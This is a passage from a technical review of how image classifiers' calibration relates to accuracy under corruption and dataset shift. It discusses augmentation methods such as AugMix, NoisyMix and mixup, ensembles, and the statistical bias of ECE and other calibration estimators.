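
PixMix and AugMix made almost the same number of errors, but PixMix had about half AugMix's calibration error on both test sets, a difference that accuracy can't explain. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Ahmad and colleagues seem to have copied the AugMix figures from the PixMix study, where they are identical, and their own PixMix network had an error rate on CIFAR-100-C five points higher than the original's. LayerMix was also clearly better calibrated than IPMix at about the same error rate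 on CIFAR-100-C.

The paper's main summary table makes the improvement look larger than it is, because it lists calibration errors on clean images for PixMix, IPMix and LayerMix but on corrupted images for the older methods. It lists LayerMix at 5.9 points and standard training at 31.2, but LayerMix's error on the same corrupted images is 8.0.

*IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) compared eight methods on ImageNet-C, and the correlation between mean corruption error and RMS calibration error is 0.83, close to the PixMix result. On CIFAR-100, it compared three ways of combining the operations, with corruption errors of 27.4%, 28.1% and 29.6% and calibration errors of 13.5, 3.8 and 3.6 points. These calibration figures appear to come from clean images, since the value for standard training, 14.6 points, matches the clean result in the PixMix study. If so, the first two results don't show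 that methods with nearly equal robustness can differ in calibration on corrupted images. *InstructMixup* (2026) doesn't allow a comparison because it reports calibration on CIFAR-100 and corruption results on ImageNet.

A test on traffic signs, which measured ECE instead of RMS error, gives clearer evidence. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on images to which a generative model had added realistic snow or rain. Under the heaviest rain, the simplest version of this method had an accuracy of 59.2% and an ECE of about 20 to 22 points, compared with 57.9% and more than 30 points for standard training. At fixed confidence, a 1.3-point accuracy gain can lower ECE by at most 1.3 points, so most of the improvement must have come from changes in confidence. Unlike AugMix or PixMix, however, this method trains on the same kind of corruption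 it is tested on.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also tried AugMix, again without the consistency loss. Under the same heavy rain, accuracy fell to 29.7% and ECE rose to 54.6 points, both far worse than with standard training. AugMix's accuracy and calibration worsened together on these images, as they had improved together on CIFAR.

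## Can calibration under corruption change while accuracy does not?

On a causal reading, "merely follows" means that a training method would not improve calibration if accuracy were held fixed. Training changes that barely affect accuracy test this more directly than correlations across methods do.

*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) reports eight methods with nearly equal accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. With a 50-layer ResNet, their accuracies ranged only from 70.9% to 72.8%, but their ECEs ranged from 8.8 to 16.5 points. The most and least accurate of the eight had almost the same ECE. With a Wide ResNet, two methods differed by 0.1 points in accuracy (72.1% and 72.2%) but by 8.2 points in ECE (17.7 and 9.5).

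### A penalty on steep changes in the loss

The penalty that Hu and colleagues added to NoisyMix produced a still larger change. Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022) built NoisyMix from several existing methods. It blends examples along with their labels, and the blending can happen either in the images or in features inside the network. It also penalizes the network for predicting differently on ordinary images and on copies altered as in AugMix.

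Hu and colleagues' penalty comes from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a network for a worst case instead of the average case. Imagine every dataset that one could make by shifting the training examples a small distance $\rho$. The aim is a low loss on the worst of these datasets. Finding the worst one exactly is hard, but for a small $\rho$ there is a shortcut, because shifting an example by $\rho$ raises its loss by at most about $\rho$ times the steepness of the loss at that point. Hu and colleagues therefore minimized

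$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i + \rho\,\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert\nabla \ell_i\rVert^q\Bigr)^{1/q}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$, $\lVert\nabla \ell_i\rVert$ is how steeply that loss changes as the image changes, and $q$ sets how much extra weight the steepest examples get.

The table shows NoisyMix with and without the penalty.

| Network and test set | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | ECE without penalty | ECE with penalty |
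|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10-C | 91.47% | 91.72% | 20.76 points | 7.77 points |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100-C | 71.60% | 71.46% | 21.88 points | 12.95 points |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10-C | 90.50% | 90.18% | 10.97 points | 6.46 points |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100-C | 65.67% | 65.87% | 24.59 points | 18.44 points |

Hu and colleagues also added the penalty to ordinary mixup and to a version that blends hidden features. ECE on corrupted images fell in all twelve comparisons across both networks and both test sets, and accuracy never changed by more than 1.5 points.

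### NoisyMix was underconfident

Hu and colleagues didn't report mean confidence, but the error rate and ECE imply that the ResNet without the penalty was mostly underconfident on CIFAR-10-C. Overconfident bins can contribute no more to ECE than the overall error rate, which was 8.5%. ECE was 20.8 points, so at least 12.2 of those points must be underconfidence. If every bin was underconfident, mean confidence was only about 71%, compared with 91% accuracy.

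On CIFAR-100-C, the ECE is below the error rate, so the same argument doesn't work. But in a separate run on clean CIFAR-100 images, ECE was 23.6 points and the error rate 20.4%, so the network was underconfident in at least some bins. Corruption then lowered its accuracy by eight points and its ECE by two, as expected of an underconfident network. It was therefore probably underconfident on CIFAR-100-C too.

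The likely cause is the blended labels. Mixup draws the blending weight from a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, every proportion is equally likely, and the larger of the two weights averages 75%. With $\alpha = 0.2$, one image dominates most blends, and the larger weight averages about 90%. If NoisyMix was underconfident in every bin on clean CIFAR-10, its mean confidence was about 75% at $\alpha = 1$ and 91% at $\alpha = 0.2$. The network seems to have learned this level of confidence from its blended labels and kept it on unblended images, although the match is looser at one of the two intermediate settings. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) also reports that large values of $\alpha$ in mixup tend to make predictions underconfident.

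Hu and colleagues varied $\alpha$ for NoisyMix on the ResNet, with and without a weaker version of the penalty.

| $\alpha$ | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | ECE | ECE with penalty | Accuracy, CIFAR-100-C | ECE | ECE with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91.49% | 4.17 | 2.65 | 69.04% | 4.07 | 5.74 |
| 0.4 | 91.25% | 9.29 | 7.80 | 70.22% | 11.94 | 9.20 |
| 0.6 | 90.81% | 9.22 | 4.50 | 70.22% | 10.53 | 4.89 |
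| 1.0 | 91.45% | 21.17 | 10.72 | 71.26% | 21.67 | 14.03 |

On CIFAR-10-C, raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 1 multiplied the ECE by five without changing accuracy. This shows at least as well as the penalty does that calibration can change without accuracy. It also makes the penalty look less impressive, because NoisyMix with $\alpha = 0.2$ and no penalty had a lower ECE than the penalized network in the main experiment. The penalty mostly corrected miscalibration that a lower $\alpha$ would have avoided. On CIFAR-100-C, however, the lower $\alpha$ reduced accuracy by about two points.

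The penalty seems to work by raising confidence. If the ResNet was underconfident in every bin on CIFAR-10-C both without and with the penalty, its mean confidence rose from about 71% to 84%. Across all three blending methods and all the values of $\alpha$ tested, the penalty raised ECE on corrupted images in four of 24 comparisons, each at the smallest $\alpha$ tested for that method. Weakly blended training probably left those networks overconfident on corrupted images, so extra confidence would have worsened their calibration.

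The penalty's share of the effect is less certain. Hu and colleagues used a single random seed. Two runs with the same $\alpha$ and penalty weight, but on different hardware, gave ECEs of 7.6 and 10.7 points on CIFAR-10-C. When they varied the weight fifty-fold, the ECE stayed between 7.0 and 7.9. If the penalty caused the whole effect, a higher weight would normally reduce the ECE further, so some other difference between the penalized and unpenalized runs may have contributed. The fall of 13 points is still much larger than the variation between runs.

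NoisyMix also shows that higher accuracy doesn't always bring better calibration. Compared with standard training, it raised the ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 75.5% to 91.5%, but ECE rose from 17.6 to 20.8 points. The standard network was probably overconfident and the NoisyMix network underconfident. Erichson and colleagues had described NoisyMix's probabilities as well calibrated, but Hu and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR at the blending strength used in the original NoisyMix paper.

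### Mixup inside ensembles

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues had seen the same overshoot several years earlier, in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*. Mixup and ensembles were each known to improve calibration, and the researchers tested whether the benefits add up. They trained Wide ResNets with three kinds of ensemble: deep ensembles of four networks, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes, and BatchEnsemble, in which four members share most of their weights. On clean images, adding mixup raised the accuracy of all three but worsened their calibration. For BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 83.1% and ECE from 2.8 to 9.7 points.

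Wen and colleagues called the cause compounding underconfidence. Soft labels make each network less confident, and averaging lowers confidence again. Suppose one network gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20%, and another gives "cat" 30% and "dog" 70%. Their average is 55% for "cat", well below the 75% that the two networks' confidences average. In general, with $p_k^{(j)}$ for the probability that member $j$ of $M$ gives to class $k$,

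$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_j p_k^{(j)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \max_k p_k^{(j)}$$

An ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average, and it is usually more accurate. Both effects narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy when the members are overconfident, but widen it when mixup has already made them underconfident. Label smoothing caused the same problem in ensembles, especially at high strengths, while AugMix, which does not change the labels, did not.

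Their correction, CAMixup, applies mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. After every pass through the training data, it compares accuracy with mean confidence for each class on held-out images to choose which classes get mixup in the next pass. On CIFAR-10, cats and dogs got mixup in more than 80% of the passes, and cars and ships in fewer than 10%. The table gives the results for deep ensembles on CIFAR-10.

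| Training | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | ECE, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.7% | 0.8 points | 76.8% | 9.8 points |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 6.2 points | 83.3% | 8.0 points |
| CAMixup | 97.0% | 1.9 points | 83.0% | 4.4 points |
| AugMix | 97.4% | 0.6 points | 89.5% | 3.3 points |
| AugMix and mixup | 97.6% | 2.7 points | 90.0% | 4.3 points |

Mixup did harm mainly on clean images. On corrupted ones, where networks tend to be overconfident, it improved both accuracy and calibration over standard training. But in two cases on CIFAR-10-C, only one of the two improved. CAMixup nearly halved mixup's ECE but was slightly less accurate. Adding mixup to AugMix raised accuracy by half a point but also raised ECE by a point. On CIFAR-100-C, the same addition raised both by about a point.

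CAMixup's advantage on corrupted images does not hold in every setting, though. With BatchEnsemble, CAMixup had about the same ECE as ordinary mixup on both corrupted test sets. When combined with AugMix in deep ensembles, it helped on CIFAR-100-C but not on CIFAR-10-C.

### Natural shifts

Blur and noise filters cover a narrow range of image changes, and methods that work on them may fail on the changes a classifier meets in deployment. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts. They trained some models on mammograms from one scanner and tested them on mammograms from others. Other tasks involved shifts between hospitals that stain tissue differently or between wildlife cameras in different places. The tasks also included chest X-rays, retinal photographs and everyday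 pictures.

Roschewitz and colleagues first compared ways of correcting confidence after training. Most of these, including temperature scaling, leave accuracy unchanged. They fitted the corrections on ordinary images alone, which often falls short under severe shift, and also tried adding a small set of unrelated images, about a tenth as many as the ordinary ones. The added images were photographs of textures, and they used the same ones for every task, including mammograms. Since a texture belongs to none of the classes, they labelled each one as equally likely to belong to any of them. Confidence on a texture then counts as a mistake, which favours a higher temperature and so lower confidence on every image.

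On all eight tasks, the corrections fitted with textures gave the best calibration under shift, whichever loss the networks had been trained with. Whether the textures resembled the task's images made no difference. The results held for models trained from scratch and for models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones.

Changing the training loss gave similar improvements without any correction afterwards. Neither label smoothing nor entropy regularization, which rewards the network for spreading its probability over more classes, was consistently effective alone. Combining them gave the lowest uncorrected ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks for models trained from scratch. The combination halved ECE relative to standard training on two tasks with everyday pictures, where the shifted images showed unfamiliar subtypes of familiar categories. Roschewitz and colleagues found no consistent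 difference between the losses in balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes). Accuracy did vary slightly between losses, but it is hard to attribute a halved ECE to such small and inconsistent changes.

Both approaches often made calibration worse on ordinary test images. With the textures, this trade-off appeared on five of the eight tasks, as one would expect from lowering confidence on all images.

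The advice reversed for ensembles of three models, because fitting with textures often worsened their calibration under shift, including on the retinal, mammogram and tissue tasks. A plausible reason is that averaging had already lowered confidence and the textures lowered it further, leaving the ensembles underconfident. Correcting each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift than correcting the finished ensemble. The lower confidence from averaging is useful when the images change, and fitting a temperature to the finished ensemble on clean images probably removes it.

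### Early stopping points and skin lesions

Two studies from October 2026 report better calibration with accuracy or a related measure almost unchanged, although neither settles the matter for corrupted images.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, started from the observation that networks are often best calibrated partway through training. On CIFAR-10, a 50-layer ResNet reached its lowest ECE at about the 60th of 200 passes through the data, and further training raised its confidence a lot but its accuracy only a little. They saved the network at that point and used it as a reference for the rest of training. One penalty kept the final network's predictions close to the saved network's for the same image. Another kept them close to probabilities based on how near the image was to each class's average in the saved network's internal features. In effect, the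 penalties softened each training image's label by its own amount.

Xie and colleagues' method reduced ECE from 3.4 to 0.5 points on clean CIFAR-10, while accuracy went from 94.57% to 94.63%. On clean CIFAR-100, it reduced a pretrained Vision Transformer's ECE from 9.6 to 0.9 points, again with almost no change in accuracy. They also plotted ECE on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, where their method was better calibrated than most of the other methods at every severity, but they gave no accuracy figures for the corrupted images. The method might have made the network more accurate on those images, so this result doesn't establish a calibration gain at fixed accuracy.

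*Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification* (May, Caton and Dondio, 2026) tested augmentation on photographs of skin lesions. With TrivialAugment, an automated augmentation method, the ECE of a small network fell from 5.0 to 1.8 points. Its AUROC, which here measures how well the scores rank melanomas above harmless lesions, was 0.8808 before and 0.8802 after. The ECE of a somewhat larger network started lower, at 2.1 points, and fell to 1.7.

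Accuracy can change even when AUROC doesn't, especially in this dataset, where harmless lesions outnumber melanomas by about 55 to 1. A modest shift in all the scores could correct the classification of many harmless lesions without changing the ranking. May and colleagues didn't report accuracy. Their test images came from the same collection as the training images, had no added corruption, and probably included only about 60 melanomas.

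### Better knowledge of mistakes, or a different level of confidence?

A classifier can become better calibrated at fixed accuracy without its confidence scores getting any better at separating correct labels from mistakes. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 corrupted images, all at 90% confidence, and gets 700 right. Its ECE is 20 points. Setting every confidence to 70% lowers the ECE to zero, but the scores still don't distinguish between the labels, so a person who checks 500 of them finds about 150 of the 300 mistakes. The ECE also falls to zero if the classifier instead gives 95% confidence to 500 labels, of which 475 are right, and 45% to the other 500, of which 225 are right. Checking the 500 least confident labels then finds 275 of the mistakes.

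*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) makes the same point with two simulated models whose confidences differ by a constant, which gives them different ECEs but the same rankings. The paper adds that temperature scaling doesn't affect the detection of mistakes either. This holds exactly with two classes but only roughly with more. For example, logits of (2, 1.9, −10) give a confidence of 52%, and logits of (1, 0, 0) give 58%. At a temperature of 2, the confidences become 51% and 45%, so their order reverses.

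Most of the gains at fixed accuracy look like changes in the overall level of confidence. Roschewitz and colleagues compared a single temperature for all images with a method that chooses a temperature for each image, to lower confidence most where the network is likely to be wrong. Once both had access to the textures, the single temperature did at least as well. Label smoothing with entropy regularization also lost its advantage after recalibration, when no training loss was consistently better than any other. If those losses had made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, some advantage should have remained. The trade-off with clean images also suggests this, because if the network could identify the images it was likely to get wrong, it could lower its confidence only on those.

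Some methods even make mistakes harder to detect. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) found that mixup, label smoothing and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies correctly and confidently, typically improve calibration by lowering confidence on all images. Correct answers became underconfident, and their confidence overlapped more with that of wrong answers. Overall ECE improved, but ECE on correct answers got worse. The paper also found that a different training strategy improved both calibration and the detection of mistakes.

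Xie and colleagues' method is a better candidate for a gain in knowledge. Under standard training, the network ended up almost as confident on images that the saved network had been uncertain about as on the rest. With the penalties, its confidence on those images stayed lower, while its confidence on easy images remained high. The network also became slightly better at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, with an average gain of 1.3 points in AUROC. But Xie and colleagues didn't test whether it became better at spotting misclassified blurry photographs, which is a different task from spotting a picture from another dataset.

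NoisyMix's penalty probably improved calibration by raising confidence. A general rise in confidence would explain why calibration improved greatly after strong blending and worsened after weak blending. Hu and colleagues didn't measure whether confidence rose more on right answers than on wrong ones.

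## Can the way calibration error is estimated create or hide the link?

A classifier's true calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy at every exact level of confidence. Estimates that group images into bins by confidence can be too low, because wide bins can hide miscalibration, or too high, because chance variation in bins with few images looks like miscalibration. This chance variation also depends on accuracy, so it can make accuracy and calibration seem linked when they aren't.

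### Wide bins and small bins

Binning can hide calibration error because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin holds 100 predictions at 85% confidence, of which 95 are right, and 100 at 95% confidence, of which 85 are right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though confidence is off by 10 points in both groups. Putting the two groups in separate bins would reveal the error. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) gives a short proof that, ignoring sampling noise, binning can lower the measured error but not raise it.

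Chance works in the other direction. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions at 50% confidence, it will rarely get exactly 50 right. The accuracy measured in a bin of $n$ images with true accuracy $a$ has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

| Images per bin | 50% accuracy | 80% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 4.0 points | 2.2 points |
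| 400 | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |
| 2,500 | 1.0 points | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |

These chance differences don't cancel across bins, because the ECE averages their absolute values. Their average size is about 80% of their standard deviation. With 100 images per bin, a perfectly calibrated classifier with a true accuracy of 50% in every bin would have a measured ECE of about 4 points, while one with 95% would have about 1.7 points. The more accurate classifier would seem better calibrated, although both are perfectly calibrated.

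The pattern reverses below 50% accuracy. At 10% accuracy, the standard deviation in a bin of 100 images is 3 points, which is less than at 50%. On very severely corrupted images, a further loss of accuracy can therefore reduce the noise.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured these biases by simulation. They fitted curves to the confidence and accuracy of ten real image classifiers, then generated artificial predictions from the curves, so that they had realistic data and knew the true calibration error. They used the squared version of the error, as the AugMix paper does.

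The usual estimate of calibration error could be too high or too low, but its upward bias was largest for well-calibrated classifiers. Even with 5,000 predictions, a perfectly calibrated classifier could appear to be off by 2 points. In another simulation, reliably detecting a true error of 2 points took more than 10,000 predictions, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points could be detected reliably. The upward bias can hide part of a real improvement because it adds more to the low calibration error of a good method than to the high error of a poor one.

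### A trend that depends on the number of bins

Minderer and colleagues found a case in which the number of bins used to estimate ECE determined whether more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated. They compared BiT models that differed in size, pretraining data and length of pretraining, all on clean ImageNet images. After temperature scaling, ECE was almost a straight-line function of classification error, but the line sloped up or down depending on the number of bins.

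To explain this, they worked out the bias for the squared difference between confidence and accuracy in one bin. Let $A$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $C$ be the confidence, and let $n_m$ be the number of images in bin $m$. The estimate is too high, on average, by

$$\frac{1}{n_m}\bigl(\mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[C] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[C, A]\bigr)$$

All three terms refer to predictions within the bin. The first is the variation between right and wrong answers, which equals $a(1-a)$ for a bin with accuracy $a$. It is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and about 0.05 at 95%. The second is the variation in confidence, which is small when the bin is narrow. The third lowers the bias when the classifier is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Minderer and colleagues noted that more accurate models have lower bias both because their answers vary less between right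 and wrong and because their confidence tracks correctness more closely.

Doubling the number of bins halves the number of images in each and so roughly doubles this bias. For models above 50% accuracy, using more bins therefore raises the measured error of less accurate models the most. The invented example below uses 40,000 test images, as in the BiT comparison, and assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the bins, which produces the largest noise possible at each accuracy.

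| Invented network | Accuracy | True RMS calibration error | Measured with 15 bins | Measured with 500 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 2.0 points | 2.2 points | 5.5 points |
| Large | 85% | 2.5 points | 2.6 points | 4.7 points |

The small network is better calibrated, but with 500 bins it appears to be worse.

Temperature scaling makes such reversals more likely because it removes much of the true miscalibration and leaves the noise. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* reports this effect in 117,702 small networks, using 5 to 500 bins. After temperature scaling, the typical ECE doubled at 100 bins and rose fivefold at 500. On CIFAR-10, 8,000 images remained for testing, so 500 bins held an average of 16 images each. The ranking of networks at 500 bins barely correlated with the ranking at 100. Without temperature scaling, ECE depended less on the number of bins.

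The BiT reversal occurred on clean images, where the ECE after temperature scaling was only two or three points. With 100 bins of 400 images, the noise in a bin at 50% accuracy is about as large as that ECE. Calibration errors on corrupted images are usually much larger, so noise matters less. If a bin is truly overconfident by 20 points, the measured difference might be 18 in one sample and 22 in another, but the average stays at 20. Minderer and colleagues also repeated their ImageNet-C comparison with 15 and 100 bins, with bins of equal width and bins holding equal numbers of images, and with absolute and squared differences. The values changed, but the relationships between the models stayed much the same.

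### How much noise is in the AugMix results?

Hendrycks and colleagues' AugMix experiments use bins of 100 predictions, which are small enough for noise to matter. We can use the formula for squared differences to estimate how much of their reported RMS calibration error is noise.

With standard training, average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 71.0%. If confidence hardly varies within a bin, noise alone would produce an RMS error of at most about $\sqrt{0.71 \times 0.29 / 100}$, or 4.5 points. For AugMix, which had 87.5% accuracy, the limit is 3.3 points. The actual noise is probably lower, since mistakes are usually concentrated in the low-confidence bins.

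The squared noise adds to the squared true error, so noise has little effect on a large value. Removing the maximum noise lowers the error for standard training from 23.0 to 22.5 points and for AugMix from 8.5 to 7.8, so the difference between them grows slightly, from 14.5 to 14.7 points. If AugMix had reduced only the noise, the reported error would have fallen by about 0.2 points. Removing the noise would lower the errors for mixup and adversarial training by less than a point each, so the binning doesn't explain their large advantage over standard training either.

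Smaller differences are less reliable. On the DenseNet, AugMix's calibration error on corrupted images was 1.2 points lower than mixup's, and noise could account for about a quarter of that. On clean images, noise can make up most of the measured error. One AugMix network with a 6.5% error rate had a reported RMS calibration error of 2.2 points, which is compatible with perfect calibration because noise could contribute up to 2.5 points at that error rate.

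### Correcting for noise

Because the expected noise in a bin depends on its accuracy and size, researchers can estimate it and subtract it. A common debiased estimator of the squared calibration error is

$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\left[(\mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m)^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}_m(1-\mathrm{acc}_m)}{n_m - 1}\right]$$

Suppose a bin of 100 images has a mean confidence of 66% and an accuracy of 60%. The squared difference is 36 squared percentage points. Subtracting the estimated noise of about 24 leaves 12, which corresponds to a difference of about 3.5 points instead of 6. With a mean confidence of 64%, the result would be about 16 − 24 = −8. Negative values have to stay in the sum because they offset bins in which chance made the difference too large.

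*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that this correction greatly reduces the number of images needed when there are many bins. To estimate calibration error to a given accuracy, the usual method needs images in proportion to the number of bins, while the debiased method needs them in proportion to the square root of that number. With 100 times as many bins, the usual method needs about 100 times as many images and the debiased method about 10 times as many.

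Roelofs and colleagues compared a debiased estimator with their own, which keeps adding bins as long as no bin has lower accuracy than a less confident one. Their estimator had less bias for realistic, miscalibrated classifiers, while the debiased one did better when calibration was perfect. Both did better than the usual method. Bins with equal numbers of images also gave less bias than bins of equal width, because most predictions on CIFAR are highly confident and leave the low-confidence equal-width bins nearly empty.

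The choice of estimator can change which recalibration method looks best. Roelofs and colleagues used different estimators to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten classifiers. The usual ECE led to the same choice as a more careful estimate of the true error for three classifiers, and their own estimator did so for seven. However, their estimator assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which they justified for test images that resemble the training images. This assumption is less safe for corrupted images, because a network may be wrong most often where it is very confident.

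Researchers can also repeat the measurement with several bin counts, as *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* recommends. If the sign of a trend changes, as it did for BiT, the data don't support a claim in either direction.

Test sets should also be the same size. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images, so each of 100 bins holds 75, compared with 400 in Minderer and colleagues' ImageNet-C tests. In a bin at 50% accuracy, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is 5.8 points with 75 images and 2.5 with 400. A network could appear worse calibrated on ImageNet-A just because the test set is smaller. Drawing random samples of equal size would remove this difference.

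Pooling all 75 versions of ImageNet-C into one large set would reduce the noise in the estimate of calibration error, but it could hide miscalibration. If a network is overconfident on noisy images and underconfident on brightened ones, the two errors can cancel in a shared bin.

### Measures without bins

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, replaced bins with pairs of neighbouring predictions. Their measure, rankECE, starts by sorting the predictions by confidence. Let $c_i$ be the confidence of prediction $i$ in this order, and let $a_i$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The estimate is

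$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(a_i-c_i)(a_{i+1}-c_{i+1})$$

Neighbouring predictions have nearly the same confidence, but chance affects them independently. Suppose a classifier is right 60% of the time at 80% confidence. The difference $a_i - c_i$ is 0.2 for a right answer and −0.8 for a wrong one, and averages −0.2. The product of the differences for two independent predictions then averages 0.04, the square of the true 20-point error. If the classifier were right 80% of the time, the product would average zero, so noise would not count as miscalibration.

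Chatterjee and Barber proved that the expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error. It can fall below that error, but only slightly unless accuracy changes erratically with confidence. No method can estimate the error well in every case, because accuracy could vary between neighbouring confidence levels too finely for any finite test set to reveal. They developed the measure for yes-or-no predictions, which could include whether a classifier's answer is right, and tested it on simulated data and product reviews rather than images.

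*V-ECE* describes another measure that tends to underestimate calibration error. This measure fits a correction to the classifier's probabilities on one part of the test set, then calculates how much the correction reduces a suitable loss on the rest. The best possible correction would recover the whole calibration error, but an imperfect one recovers less on average. In tests built from real classifiers with known true calibration errors, the measure was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-class problems and the most accurate of five for problems with more classes.

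*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) proposes a calibration measure based on kernels, which are functions that score how similar two inputs are. For a given set of class probabilities, the measure uses similar predictions to estimate how often each class is correct, then compares that estimate with the probabilities. It covers all the classes, not just the predicted one, and is designed to depend less than ECE does on how often a classifier makes each prediction.

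That difference affects how closely measured calibration error follows accuracy. Suppose a classifier makes 60% of its predictions at 95% confidence, and 95% of those are correct. It makes the rest at 60% confidence, and only 40% of those are correct. Its accuracy is 73% and its ECE is 8 points. If better training moves half of the second group into the first, and accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy rises to 84% and ECE falls to 4 points, although the classifier is just as overconfident at 60% as before. The kernel measure should change much less.

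Moskvichev and Sejdinovic tested this stability with a ResNet and a Vision Transformer on 1,000 ImageNet images, changing the brightness from −50% to +50% in steps of 10%. Their measure barely changed, and the transformer was better calibrated by that measure at every brightness level. By an earlier kernel measure, the better-calibrated network varied with brightness. They did not compute ECE because their version would have required bins for whole sets of 1,000 class probabilities.

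They expected each network's true miscalibration to stay about the same as the brightness changed, but didn't test this. Brightness is one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, where calibration usually gets worse as severity increases. The stable values could therefore mean that the measure is unaffected by an irrelevant change in the mix of predictions, or that it fails to detect a real loss of calibration. Its estimate is also biased, although its rankings were fairly consistent on small samples. In 1,000 random samples of 500 CIFAR-10 images, it ranked three networks and a uniform guesser in the same order as on the full test set 700 times, while the earlier kernel measure did so slightly more than half the time.

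## How can an evaluation separate the two effects?

Suppose a new augmentation method makes a network both more accurate and better calibrated on corrupted images. Researchers can use predictions they already have to test the accounting reading (whether the accuracy gain, at unchanged confidence, is large enough to explain the calibration gain) and the predictive reading (whether other networks of that accuracy are equally well calibrated). Testing the causal reading requires training more networks, and even then the conclusion depends on assumptions.

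### Averages at each severity

The simplest step is to report accuracy, mean confidence and the signed gap between them on clean images and at each severity. For a network that is overconfident in every bin, the accuracy gain is large enough to account for the whole fall in ECE if mean confidence stayed the same or rose. If mean confidence fell, the accuracy gain accounts for only part of the fall in ECE. The ECE should be reported beside the signed gap, because overconfidence in some bins can cancel underconfidence in others when the gap is computed.

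The table should include clean images because some methods improve calibration on corrupted images but worsen it on clean ones. In their satellite study, Lehmann and colleagues replaced the simple classifier on top of each encoder with a Gaussian process, which is designed to be less certain about unfamiliar inputs. This roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

It also helps to report mean confidence separately for right and wrong answers, written $c_r$ and $c_w$. Yang and colleagues proved that if two models share these confidence distributions and are overconfident in every bin, an accuracy gain of $\Delta a$ lowers ECE by

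$$\Delta a\,(1 - c_r + c_w)$$

A larger fall means that the new method also changed how confident the network is when it is right or when it is wrong.

Yang and colleagues recomputed the ECE of language models at a common accuracy. For example, to lower a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, they would weight each right answer by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each wrong answer by 0.4/0.2 = 2. In some settings, this reversed more than half of the rankings between a small and a large model. Reversals were much more common when the two models' accuracies differed by more than 10 points. As a check, they also compared models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, which typically kept 78% of the questions.

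The reweighted figures are easy to misread, though. Suppose one classifier is 80% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Another is 70% confident and right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 10 points. Reweighting the first to 60% accuracy raises its ECE to 20 points, which makes it look worse than the second. The first is still better calibrated, and the reweighted result shows only that it would be worse calibrated if it made more mistakes without becoming less confident.

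### Splitting the Brier score

The same saved predictions can show whether a network has become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The top-label Brier score considers only the predicted class. Let $c_i$ be the confidence of prediction $i$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If all the predictions in a bin have the same confidence, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i-a_i)^2 = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\mathrm{conf}_m-\mathrm{acc}_m)^2 + \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\mathrm{acc}_m(1-\mathrm{acc}_m)$$

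The first term on the right is the squared RMS calibration error. The second, called refinement, is small when the answers in each bin are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) traces this split to work by Sanders in 1963. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes refinement as the lowest Brier score possible for a given set of bins, achieved by replacing each bin's confidence with its accuracy.

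The three-bin classifier from the first section has a squared calibration error of 0.0235 and a refinement of 0.2153, which add up to a Brier score of 0.2388. Setting every confidence to the overall accuracy of 66.5% removes the calibration error but raises the refinement to 0.2228. The Brier score still improves to 0.2228, so reporting it alone would hide the fact that the confidences no longer distinguish between any two answers.

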